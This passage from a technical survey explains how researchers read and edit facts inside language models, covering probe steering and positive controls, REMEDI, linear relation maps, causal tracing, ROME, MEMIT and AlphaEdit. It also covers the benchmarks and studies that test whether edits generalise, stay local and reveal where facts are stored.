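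### When nothing happens

If steering along a probe's direction changes nothing, the model may not use the information. It's also possible that the steering was too weak or applied in the wrong layer, that the direction was ineffective for steering, or that later layers recovered the information from elsewhere. A tester can narrow down the explanations with a positive control, which uses the same steering setup to try to produce an effect that should certainly occur.

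Besides the swap, Han and colleagues tried to steer Qwen3.5-4B along the direction that most increased a probe's preference for a chosen candidate. As a positive control, they steered at the place where the model writes its final answer, which is where changing the answer should have been easiest. This changed none of 400 answers. Steering elsewhere changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases, so the code was running. They had decided beforehand that a failure of the control would make the experiment uninterpretable, so they drew no conclusion either way.

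In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) draw a conclusion from a null result. They found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that separated gains and losses on paper from settled ones, a distinction that affects how people gamble. Adding the direction raised the model's average bet by 7 francs, on a scale from 1 to 1,000, and subtracting it with equal strength raised the average by 12. The median change was zero both times. If the direction controlled betting, reversing its sign should reverse the effect, so this is reasonable evidence that it doesn't.

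The vector's failure to change the bets is weaker evidence that the model ignores the distinction. As a positive control, Walsh and Barkett asked the model to label each case as settled or on paper. Strong steering raised the share of "settled" labels only from 14.0% to 19.8%, and the control used a slightly different direction. If the vector hardly changes how the model classifies a case, we can't learn much from the bets about whether the model uses that classification. Also, at the negative setting, about a third of responses lacked the two numbers the task required.

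For the Eiffel Tower, replacing the whole hidden state with the one from "Colosseum" would be a good positive control. If this produces "Rome" but editing along the probe's direction has no effect at the same layer and token, the direction is probably the problem. If neither works, the tester should try another layer or token before concluding anything about the model.

### Choosing a direction for an edit

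A tester should choose a direction by its effect on the output, and use probe accuracy only to decide which layers and directions to try. On present evidence, the difference of means is the best starting point. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, this is the average hidden state for landmarks in Rome minus the average for landmarks in Paris, taken from prompts like those the edit has to handle. Two other directions are also worth trying. One is the average of several probes, which worked for Balp-Straffon and colleagues, although they did not steer with the difference of means. The other is a direction trained from the start to change the output, as in REMEDI.

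The tester then adjusts each candidate's strength until all of them disturb unrelated text equally, and compares how far they move the margin from Paris towards Rome on prompts that weren't used to find them. The model should still place the Louvre in Paris. If the best candidate does no better than a random vector with the same side effects, the tester hasn't found a direction to use for editing, however accurate the probe was.

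## Using one learned encoding both to read and to change a fact

Hernandez and colleagues proposed REMEDI to link prompting, probing and editing. Given a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Rome", REMEDI turns the words "is located in Rome" into a vector. Adding this vector to the hidden state at "Tower" should make the model place the tower in Rome. Comparing the vector with an unaltered hidden state should show whether the model already places the tower there.

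### From a sentence to an edit

Let $h_{\text{entity}}$ be the hidden state at the last token of the entity's name, at one chosen layer. The tester then runs the model on the sentence that states the new fact and averages the hidden states of the tokens after the name, which gives $h_{\text{attr}}$. The edited hidden state is

$$z = h_{\text{entity}} + W h_{\text{attr}} + b$$

The model continues running with $z$ in place of $h_{\text{entity}}$. The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$, which are the same for every entity and attribute, translate the model's representation of a phrase into a vector that has the right effect at an entity's name.

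Hernandez and colleagues adjust $W$ and $b$ according to what the model outputs with the edit in place, and leave the model's own weights unchanged. They decided against finding $W$ by training a classifier to predict from $h_{\text{entity}}$ and $h_{\text{attr}}$ whether the entity has the attribute, because a direction that separates facts well may not change the output.

After this training, editing in a new fact requires only a new sentence. In the main test, 1,689 of the 5,000 edits used an attribute that had not appeared in training. Of these edits, 95.5% succeeded, compared with 99.5% of the others.

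### Three training losses

Each training example contains a prompt, the attribute to add, the new answer and the old one. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the new answer is "Rome" and the old one is "Paris". Let $P_z$ be the model's probabilities with the edit in place and $P$ its ordinary ones. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-\log P_z(\text{Rome})}_{\text{new answer}} + \lambda_1 \underbrace{\log P_z(\text{Paris})}_{\text{old answer}} + \lambda_2 \underbrace{\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid x_{<i}) \,\Vert\, P(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\big)}_{\text{words in between}}$$

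The first loss falls as "Rome" becomes more likely, and the second falls as "Paris" becomes less likely. With $\lambda_1 = 1$, the setting for replacing known facts, their sum is the answer margin between Paris and Rome. In the invented example from the section on prompts, this margin starts at 3.56. If the edit changed the probability of "Paris" to 0.03 and "Rome" to 0.60, the margin would fall to −3.00.

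The third loss covers the tokens between the name and the answer. It uses the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Without this loss, training could settle on a vector that makes the model output "Rome" at every position, when it should still predict a word such as "is" after "Tower". None of the losses measures whether the model still describes the tower as made of iron, or as a tower at all.

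### The same vector as a probe

To read a fact, the tester computes the vector that REMEDI would add, $d = W h_{\text{attr}} + b$, and takes its inner product with the unedited hidden state:

$$\text{score} = h_{\text{entity}}^\top d$$

The tester does this once for "is located in Paris" and once for "is located in Rome". If Rome scores higher, REMEDI predicts that the model will get the question wrong.

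In an invented example where hidden states have two numbers, suppose the state at "Tower" is (3, 1), the vector for Paris is (2, 0) and the vector for Rome is (1, 2). Paris scores 6 and Rome scores 5, so REMEDI predicts that the model will answer "Paris". To edit the fact, the tester adds the Rome vector to the state, which gives (4, 3). Paris then scores 8 and Rome scores 10.

Adding a vector to a hidden state always raises that vector's own score by the square of its length (here 5), whatever the model does next, so that second reading is not evidence that the edit worked. The tester also has to supply both cities, because REMEDI can compare candidates but can't generate them.

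### How well the edits worked

The first test used short professional biographies and GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. The prompt gave one sentence about a person, identified only by first name, followed by "[Name] has the occupation of". An answer counted as correct if GPT-J ranked the true occupation first among 28. Accuracy was 55% with the prompt alone and 71% with REMEDI, although REMEDI's vector came from the sentence already in the prompt. One sentence described Emily as a specialist in pediatric trauma and limb reconstruction. GPT-J's top-ranked occupation for her was physical therapist without the edit and surgeon with it.

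Without the biographical sentence in the prompt, accuracy was 5%, close to chance. The edit raised it to 66%, so the vector alone worked better than the sentence alone. This comparison favours REMEDI, though, because $W$ and $b$ were learned from 5,000 labelled biographies, while the prompt contained no worked examples. In Llama-2-13b, accuracy with the sentence was already 71%, and adding the vector raised it only to 72%.

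The second test replaced known facts, using the CounterFact benchmark, which pairs true facts with false replacements. It has several measures:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more likely than the old one, on a prompt with different wording.
- The neighbourhood score is the share of answers about similar entities that the edit leaves unchanged.
- Consistency compares the model's text about the edited entity with Wikipedia articles about other things that have the new attribute.
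- Essence compares how the model completes "[Entity] is" before and after the edit.

The last two measure overlap in vocabulary and give rare words more weight. All scores in the table are out of 100, and higher is better.

| Method | Efficacy | Neighbourhood | Consistency | Essence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact stated in the prompt | 80.2 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 40.5 |
| REMEDI | 98.2 | 100.0 | 33.6 | 24.8 |
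| ROME (weight edit) | 100.0 | 79.1 | 43.0 | 27.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100.0 | 10.6 | 23.5 | 28.6 |
| Name swapped for another entity's | 79.9 | 100.0 | 33.0 | 7.5 |

REMEDI gets a perfect neighbourhood score because the tester adds the vector only at the Eiffel Tower's name, so the unmodified model answers a question about the Louvre. ROME changes weights that the model uses for every prompt. REMEDI's approach is a practical advantage when someone can apply the edit on each run, but the score doesn't show that its vectors are more precise than ROME's edits.

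The essence scores show that edits also change other facts about the subject. Some of these changes are appropriate, since a tower moved to Rome should no longer overlook the Seine. But after an edit that moved Wiener schnitzel to Japan, GPT-J described it as an anime series. After another edit assigned the sitcom *My Name Is Earl* to CBS, the model moved its broadcast dates to the 1970s.

The size of the vectors may be part of the reason. On CounterFact, they were much longer than the hidden states they modified, and an edited state was sometimes more than twice as long as the original. A vector that large could easily obscure the entity's other traits. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the edited state may need to be large for later layers to attend to it.

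Some of the changes to other answers are desirable. In a third test, REMEDI added features to everyday concepts, such as that an olive is made of metal. The probability of features that people associate with the added one, such as being shiny, rose by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 0.4 points when the prompt stated the new feature. Unrelated features rose by only 0.2 points with REMEDI, so the vector did more than raise the probability of every feature.

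### How well it detected errors

Hernandez and colleagues then used the CounterFact vectors to predict GPT-J's mistakes. For stored facts, the task was to predict when the model would prefer the false answer to the true one. For facts in context, the prompt stated the false replacement, and the task was to predict when the model would ignore it. They trained no new $W$ or $b$ for either task.

They used two scores. Let $TP$ be the errors that the method flags, $FN$ the errors it misses, $FP$ the false alarms and $TN$ the correct answers it leaves alone. Then

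$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}, \qquad \phi = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Both are 1 for perfect predictions, and $\phi$ is 0 for predictions unrelated to the errors.

| Method | Stored facts: F1 | Stored facts: φ | Facts in context: F1 | Facts in context: φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMEDI | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Probe trained on true facts | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
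| Probe trained on the model's own answers | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| REMEDI on a model with random weights | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| Classifier trained on labelled errors | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

REMEDI did better than the probe trained on true facts but far worse than the classifier trained on labelled errors. The random model's high F1 is misleading because a model with random weights should rank the false answer above the true one about half the time. At that error rate, even flagging facts by coin flip would give an F1 of about 0.5. The trained GPT-J ranked the false answer higher for only 816 of the 5,000 test facts, so flagging every fact as an error would give an F1 of about 0.28. The $\phi$ score, which depends less on how common errors are, shows that REMEDI detected almost nothing in the random model.

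REMEDI was trained only on prompts without context, so the similar $\phi$ scores for stored and contextual facts are some evidence that GPT-J represents both kinds of fact similarly. The result was weaker in the other two models. In Llama-2-13b, $\phi$ was 0.19 for stored facts and 0.07 for contextual facts, and in GPT2-XL it was 0.05 and 0.01.

### Why an effective edit makes a weak detector

The training losses may explain the gap between editing and reading. They reward a vector for changing the answer, but not for resembling the model's own representation of the fact.

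Suppose later layers compute the city from the first number in a hidden state, while the second number reflects how famous the landmark is. Adding the vector (5, 4) for Rome to the hidden state would change the answer, because the 5 changes the number that determines the city and the change in the second number has little effect. When used as a probe, the same vector adds four times the second number to the score for Rome, so famous landmarks score high for Rome wherever they are.

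A related problem is that an inner product grows with the length of the vector, and nothing in training makes the vectors for Paris and Rome equally long. If the Rome vector is much longer, it may give the larger inner product for that reason alone.

The best layers for editing and reading also differ. The CounterFact edits worked best at layer 1, before the model has added most of what it knows about the tower to the hidden state at "Tower". Hernandez and colleagues therefore chose the layer of the hidden state separately for reading, and later layers did slightly better. But a direction that means "in Rome" at layer 1 may mean something else at a later layer.

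A model can encode the right city at "Tower" and still fail to extract it at the end of the prompt. A probe applied only to the entity's name would miss this error. Training REMEDI with an added loss that rewards ranking the true fact first in unedited states would show how much of the gap comes from the training objective.

### One linear map for each relation

REMEDI learns one matrix for all relations from thousands of examples. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) calculates one matrix for each relation from the model itself, using eight examples and no training.

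Take the relation between a landmark and its country. Let $s$ be the hidden state at the last token of the landmark's name, and $o$ the final hidden state at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts "France". The layers in between compute some complicated function, $o = F(s)$. Near one landmark $s_i$, a linear function approximates it:

$$F(s) \approx F(s_i) + J_i\,(s - s_i)$$

$J_i$ is the Jacobian, the same kind of matrix that the Jacobian lens averages over general text. Averaging over eight landmarks gives a single map for the relation:

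$$o \approx \beta W s + b, \qquad W = \text{mean}(J_i), \qquad b = \text{mean}\big(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big)$$

$W$ alone underestimates how much the output changes from one subject to another. The factor $\beta$ corrects for this, and is 2.25 for GPT-J.

To read a fact, the tester applies the map to the hidden state at "Tower" and converts the result into vocabulary scores. This gives an answer without the list of candidates that REMEDI requires.

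To change the fact, the tester runs the map backwards. They take the final state $o'$ from a prompt about the Colosseum, which leads to "Italy", and calculate what change at "Tower" would produce it:

$$\tilde{s} = s + W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

$W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse that leaves out the directions $W$ almost erases. If $W$ shrinks a direction to 1% of its size, an exact inverse multiplies that direction by 100, including any noise in it. Hernandez and colleagues found that the edit had to be larger than the map implies, so they left out the division by $\beta$ that the algebra requires.

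### Where the maps work

The researchers tested 47 relations on GPT-J, using only facts the model already got right. They scored reading by faithfulness, which is how often the map's top token matches the model's, and editing by causality, which is how often the model's top token after the edit is the new answer. For 48% of the relations, the map matched the model on more than 60% of subjects.

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) repeated the reading test on OLMo 3 7B, a 2025 model, for 28 of the relations. The table compares the two studies.

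| Relation | Possible answers | Reading, GPT-J | Editing, GPT-J | Reading, OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's largest city | 24 | 92% | 99% | 92% |
| Country's capital | 24 | 88% | 99% | 88% |
| Athlete's sport | 5 | 76% | 94% | 95% |
| Country's currency | 23 | 58% | 98% | 40% |
| Landmark's country | 91 | 36% | 68% | 80% |
| Company's headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% | 54% |
| Person's father | 968 | 7% | 28% | 7% |
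| Company's chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% | 5% |

Both models fail on parents and chief executives, where there are hundreds of possible names. For landmarks, the relation closest to the Eiffel Tower example, reading works much better in the newer model. Part of that improvement may come from the test. Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and $\beta$ for each relation using the same subjects they scored, and included facts the model got wrong.

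The scores count only the first token of an answer, so they can overstate how well a map works. OLMo began its answer with "University" for 54 of the 91 people when asked where they studied, so a map could match many of those answers without identifying any university.

Editing scored higher than reading for almost every relation on GPT-J, as it did for REMEDI. This may be partly because the edit starts with more information, since $o'$ comes from a real subject with the desired answer. The map only has to move the hidden state close enough to that subject's for the later layers to produce the answer. When reading a fact, the map alone has to rank the right token above the rest of the vocabulary. Hernandez and colleagues looked at samples of text but did not otherwise test whether their edits left the subject's other traits intact. In one sample, GPT-J said that Google had created Siri and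 that it was a success within Google Maps.

The maps can also reveal a stored fact that the prompt has overridden. The researchers gave GPT-J 11,891 prompts that each stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo", and then began the sentence a third time for the model to complete. The model's top answer was true only 2% of the time. The map, applied to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first 54% of the time and in the top three 71% of the time. A tester who tells a model that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome might still be able to read "France" from the hidden state at "Tower".

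### What determines whether a map works

Rohweder and colleagues suggest that a map works when the answer is already prominent in the model's representation of the subject. They applied a lens to the prompt "[Subject] is known for", which doesn't mention the relation, and measured how highly the lens ranked the model's answer. Across the 28 relations, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. If they are right, a map should work well for the Eiffel Tower's location, because the tower is strongly associated with Paris.

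The map is less accurate for rare subjects. OLMo correctly named the capitals of 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The map gave the right capital for 7 of the 9 countries from the original dataset, but for only 5 of the 13 that Rohweder and colleagues added, which appear less often in text. It gave Paris as the capital of both Morocco and Ivory Coast. Rohweder and colleagues note that this fits *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), which found more faithful maps for subjects and objects that often occur together in the training data.

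In another experiment, Rohweder and colleagues combined $b$ from the capital relation with $W$ from the largest-city relation. The combined map still produced 12 of the 22 capitals, as many as the original map. With $W$ from a prompt about currencies, it produced 6, and $b$ alone produced none. The constant $b$ therefore seems to carry much of the information about which relation the prompt is about, while closely related relations can share a matrix. This makes it less surprising that REMEDI can work with a single $W$.

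When a map fails, the model may still encode the fact linearly. Because the method failed on chief executives, Hernandez and colleagues concluded that GPT-J retrieves those names by a more complicated, non-linear process. But Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, found that the method can miss linear structure. They compared it with trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, for four properties of sentences: language, tense, subjectivity and truth. Hernandez and colleagues' 2023 method came close to the trained probe only for truth. However, the probe had thousands of examples to learn from, and the two methods used different prompts.

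*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) supports the same conclusion for facts. With more examples per relation and a different training objective, its linear probes detected information about the answer in the subject's hidden states in all five models tested.

Neither Rohweder and colleagues nor Valer and colleagues tested the inverse edit. The editing results for REMEDI and the linear maps come from models released between 2019 and 2023, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Hernandez and colleagues noted that GPT-4 handled most of their example prompts correctly without REMEDI, so REMEDI's advantage over stating the new fact in the prompt may be smaller in current models.

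## Changing a fact in the weights

REMEDI affects only the runs in which someone applies it. After a weight edit, anyone who runs the model gets the new fact without a special prompt or extra code, but the edit can disturb other facts that depend on the same weights.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They first looked for the part of the network that matters most when a model recalls a fact, then changed the weights there.

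### Causal tracing

To find that part, they used causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of":

1. **Clean run:** the model processes the prompt normally, and the tester saves every hidden state.
2. **Corrupted run:** the tester adds random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower" before the first layer, which makes "Paris" much less likely.
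3. **Restored run:** the tester adds the noise again but replaces one hidden state with its saved value from the clean run.

If restoring a state makes "Paris" likely again, that state contains information the model uses to answer. Let $P$ be the probability of "Paris" in the clean run, $P_*$ in the corrupted run and $P_{*,h}$ in the run that restores state $h$. Then

$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h} - P_*$$

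Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points, from about 27% to about 8%. Restoring a single hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. States at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, since the model computes its answer there.

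They then restored only what the MLPs had added, or only what attention had added, in ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring a single layer's contribution had almost no effect. At the last subject token, restoring the MLPs' contribution recovered 6.6 points and restoring attention's recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. This pattern holds on average but has exceptions, such as "Windows Media Player", where the decisive token was "Windows".

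### Keys, values and the rank-one update

An MLP has two weight matrices. The first, together with a nonlinear function, turns the hidden state into a vector $k$, which Meng and colleagues call a key. The second matrix, $W$, turns the key into a value, $v = Wk$, which the layer adds to the hidden state. (Attention has its own keys and values, which are unrelated.) On this view, the key at "Tower" identifies the Eiffel Tower, and the value contains the information the layer adds about the tower. ROME keeps the key and changes the value in three steps.

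1. **Find the key.** The tester runs the model on "Eiffel Tower" after each of 50 short random texts and averages the keys at "Tower". This gives $k_*$, which depends less on the preceding words than any single key would.
2. **Find the new value.** The tester searches by gradient descent for a vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the MLP's output at "Tower".
3. **Change the matrix.** The tester calculates a new matrix $\hat{W}$ for which $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$.

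The search in the second step minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_v(\text{Rome} \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_v(\cdot \mid p') \,\Vert\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

Here $P_v$ gives the model's probabilities with $v$ in place, $p$ is the prompt about the tower's location, and the $x_j$ are the random texts. To keep the model describing a tower, the second term compares its predictions for the prompt $p'$, "Eiffel Tower is a", before and after the change. REMEDI's training losses are similar, but REMEDI learns one translation for all facts, while ROME repeats the search for each new fact.

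Many matrices satisfy $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. ROME picks the one with the smallest total squared error on the keys the layer already handles:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $C = KK^\top$, where the columns of $K$ are the existing keys. The researchers estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text. The formula comes from minimising the error with a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint. This gives $(\hat{W} - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, and multiplying by $C^{-1}$ and then by $k_*$ gives $\Lambda$. ROME's name includes "rank-one" because the change to $W$ is a column vector times a row vector.

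### A two-dimensional example

Suppose keys and values have only two numbers, and both $W$ and $C$ are the identity matrix. The key for the Eiffel Tower is $(1, 2)$, so the layer's current output is also $(1, 2)$. The search finds that the output should be $(6, 2)$, a shift of $(5, 0)$. The denominator is $1 \times 1 + 2 \times 2 = 5$, so $\Lambda = (1, 0)$ and the update is

$$\hat{W} - W = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

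Multiplying this matrix by $(1, 2)$ gives $(5, 0)$, as intended. An input of $(2, -1)$, which is at right angles to the key, gives $(0, 0)$, so the edit does not change its output. But an input of $(1, 1)$ gives $(3, 0)$. If $(1, 1)$ is the key for the Louvre, the edit also moves the Louvre more than halfway to Rome.

The matrix $C$ can reduce such side effects. $C$ is the identity matrix when the existing keys are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. If $(1, 1)$ is also an existing key, $C$ becomes $\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$ and the update becomes $\begin{pmatrix}0&2.5\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$. The shift at $(1, 1)$ falls from 3 to 2.5, but the input $(2, -1)$ now shifts by $-2.5$. ROME therefore keeps the total disturbance small for the keys that occur in ordinary text, but doesn't protect any particular fact.

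### Many facts at once

ROME was designed for one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, can insert thousands together. It puts the new keys in a matrix $K_1$ and the shifts they need in a matrix $R$, and calculates

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

$C_0$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a weight that is typically 15,000. A larger weight protects existing facts more and makes the new ones less exact. Unlike ROME, MEMIT doesn't force every new key to produce exactly the desired value. In the two-dimensional example, the tower's output shifts by 4.17 instead of 5 when $C_0$ is the identity.

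MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), because smaller changes to each matrix tend to do less damage. The tester first finds the hidden state that "Tower" should have after layer 8. They then update layer 3 to supply a sixth of the missing change, layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. They rerun the model after each update because an edit in one layer alters the keys in later ones.

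AlphaEdit, from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, goes further in protecting existing facts. It looks for directions that existing keys hardly use and allows the update to respond only to those. The tester collects the keys $K_0$ of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and finds the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$, which are directions in the space of keys. Each has an eigenvalue that measures how much the keys vary along it. The tester keeps the directions with eigenvalues below 0.01 as the columns of $\hat{U}$, and forms the projection $P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^\top$. If the eigenvalues were exactly zero, then

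$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

and every protected key would produce the same output as before. The full update is

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = R K_1^\top P\,(K_p K_p^\top P + K_1 K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

where $K_p$ contains the keys of earlier edits, which the method also tries to preserve.

The table applies these ideas to the two-dimensional example. The last row is calculated without AlphaEdit's regularising term $I$, which would make the edit inexact, and with $(1, 1)$ as the only key to protect.

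| Update | Matrix added to $W$ | Shift at (1, 2), the tower | Shift at (1, 1) | Shift at (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, identity $C$ | [[1, 2], [0, 0]] | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| ROME, (1, 1) also an existing key | [[0, 2.5], [0, 0]] | 5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| MEMIT, one layer, identity $C_0$ | [[0.83, 1.67], [0, 0]] | 4.17 | 2.5 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit, protecting (1, 1) | [[−5, 5], [0, 0]] | 5 | 0 | −15 |

The projection protects $(1, 1)$ completely, but the matrix has to be larger, and it greatly disturbs the unprotected input. This problem is worse in two dimensions than in a real layer, which has thousands of directions to choose from. Still, AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only the sampled facts, and it is only approximate because real eigenvalues are rarely zero.

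### Trained editors and external memories

MEND trains a second network to convert the gradient for a new fact into a weight change, instead of calculating the change from keys and values. Each edit is fast, but its quality depends on the edits used to train that network. SERAC leaves the original weights alone and stores the edits outside the model. A classifier decides whether a question concerns a stored edit, and if so, a separate model answers it. This protects unrelated facts as long as the classifier is right, but the original model would still answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

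As of 2022, researchers had tested SERAC with up to 75 edits. When Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts from the question-answering benchmark zsRE into GPT-J, MEMIT's edits succeeded 96.7% of the time when the question kept its original wording and 89.7% when it was paraphrased. MEND scored 19.4% and 18.6%. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored 21.0% and 19.6%, and reduced GPT-J's accuracy on unrelated facts from 27.0% to 0.9%.

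### How CounterFact scores an edit

Studies of weight edits usually report three measures, all of which can use the answer margin between the old answer and the new one:

- **Efficacy** is the share of edits that make this margin negative on the prompt used for editing.
- **Generalisation** is the same share on reworded prompts, which the REMEDI tests reported as efficacy.
- **Locality**, also called specificity, corresponds to the neighbourhood score. It is the share of prompts about other subjects, such as the Louvre, on which the margin is still positive.

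Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to measure all three. It has 21,919 records derived from ParaRel. Each contains a false fact to insert, two paraphrases, ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, and prompts for longer texts. The neighbours share the original answer, such as the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées for the Eiffel Tower. Their keys probably resemble the tower's, as $(1, 1)$ resembles $(1, 2)$, so an imprecise edit is most likely to affect them too. zsRE instead tests a random unrelated fact, and Meng and colleagues found that this test barely detects damage.

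The table gives results for single edits to GPT-2 XL, in percent.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |

ROME is the only method here that does well on all three measures. But the measures are lenient. A margin compares only two answers, so a model can pass even if it would write "London". Fifteen volunteers also compared longer texts from models with 50 edited facts. They judged ROME's texts consistent with the new fact more often than those from limited fine-tuning, but found them somewhat less fluent.

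ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues found that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may therefore still name it when asked about landmarks in Paris.

### Whether the consequences follow

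Zexuan Zhong and colleagues built MQuAKE in 2023 to test whether related answers change along with an edited fact. Answering each question requires chaining two to four facts. For the tower, one such question would be "What is the main language of the city where the Eiffel Tower stands?" Edited models usually recalled the new fact but failed on most chained questions. A system that kept the edits as text outside the model and looked them up at each step did much better.

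Cohen and colleagues studied a wider set of consequences in the same year and called them ripple effects. Giving someone a new father, for instance, may also give them new siblings, but it shouldn't change their profession. On their benchmark of about 5,000 edits, the methods that change weights often failed to update the related facts consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt scored best.

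ROME's design makes this result less surprising. The search for $v_*$ favors values that make the model output "Rome" after one kind of prompt. It does not require that later layers be able to use the new value as an intermediate step to retrieve the language spoken in Rome.

In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared editing with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge or, in their version, redirect it to a new answer. They had GPT-4o arrange concepts in economics, physics, history and biology from broad to specific, then generated multiple-choice questions that tested a changed fact directly, in reverse or as part of a chain. Their main experiments applied AlphaEdit and an unlearning method called ReLearn to 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters.

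Editing changed the target facts more effectively than unlearning, but it also altered related facts more often. In free-form answers graded by GPT-4o, Luo and colleagues report unwanted changes to related facts in 35% of cases for editing and 15% for unlearning. New facts contradicted related ones in 30% of cases for editing and 12% for unlearning. Unlearning left the old knowledge in place more often, in 35% of cases compared with 20% for editing. The paper is inconsistent about whether edits to broad or specific concepts spread more.

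As the number of training examples grew, accuracy on direct questions levelled off or fell, while answers to the reversed questions hardly changed. Luo and colleagues interpret this as the model keeping knowledge that contradicts the edit, which fits the one-way edits that ROME makes. Some of their accuracy figures are too low to show much, though, because the questions had four options and guessing would score 25%. With 10 examples, Llama-3-8B scored 25% on the changed material after editing and 16.7% after either unlearning or a light form of fine-tuning.

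### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as confirmation that middle-layer MLPs store facts. They tried the method at every layer and token of GPT-2 XL, and edits generalised best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, close to where they had measured the largest average effects with causal tracing.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether this match holds for individual facts. For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they measured the tracing effect at each of several layers and how far a ROME edit at that layer raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible increase. If an edit has to reach the place where the fact is stored, it should work best where the tracing effect is large.

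A larger tracing effect did not predict a more successful edit. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which may have left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured paraphrases and neighbouring subjects. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, using ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. In these tests the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most on an artificial task that copied the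 tracing set-up, in which the model had to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name.

So if someone edits layer 6 and the model then places the tower in Rome, that is very weak evidence that layer 6 stored Paris. Hase and colleagues suggest that a strong edit in one layer can override information that other layers add. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about changes to hidden states. In its example, the best edits at randomly chosen places worked about as well as retraining the whole model.

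Tracing did correctly suggest which token to edit. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that ROME works better on average at the last subject token than elsewhere. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that a model could store a fact equally well in any of the middle MLP layers, which would explain why edits succeed in so many of them. But if so, a successful edit shows only that a layer can store a fact, not that the model originally stored it there.

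Another reply is that causal tracing is the wrong way to locate facts for editing. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo and colleagues selected components by their role in looking up facts instead of their effect on the output. Edits to those components held up better when the format of the question changed. This gives good reason to think that understanding a mechanism can help with editing, but a successful edit still doesn't show where the fact is stored.

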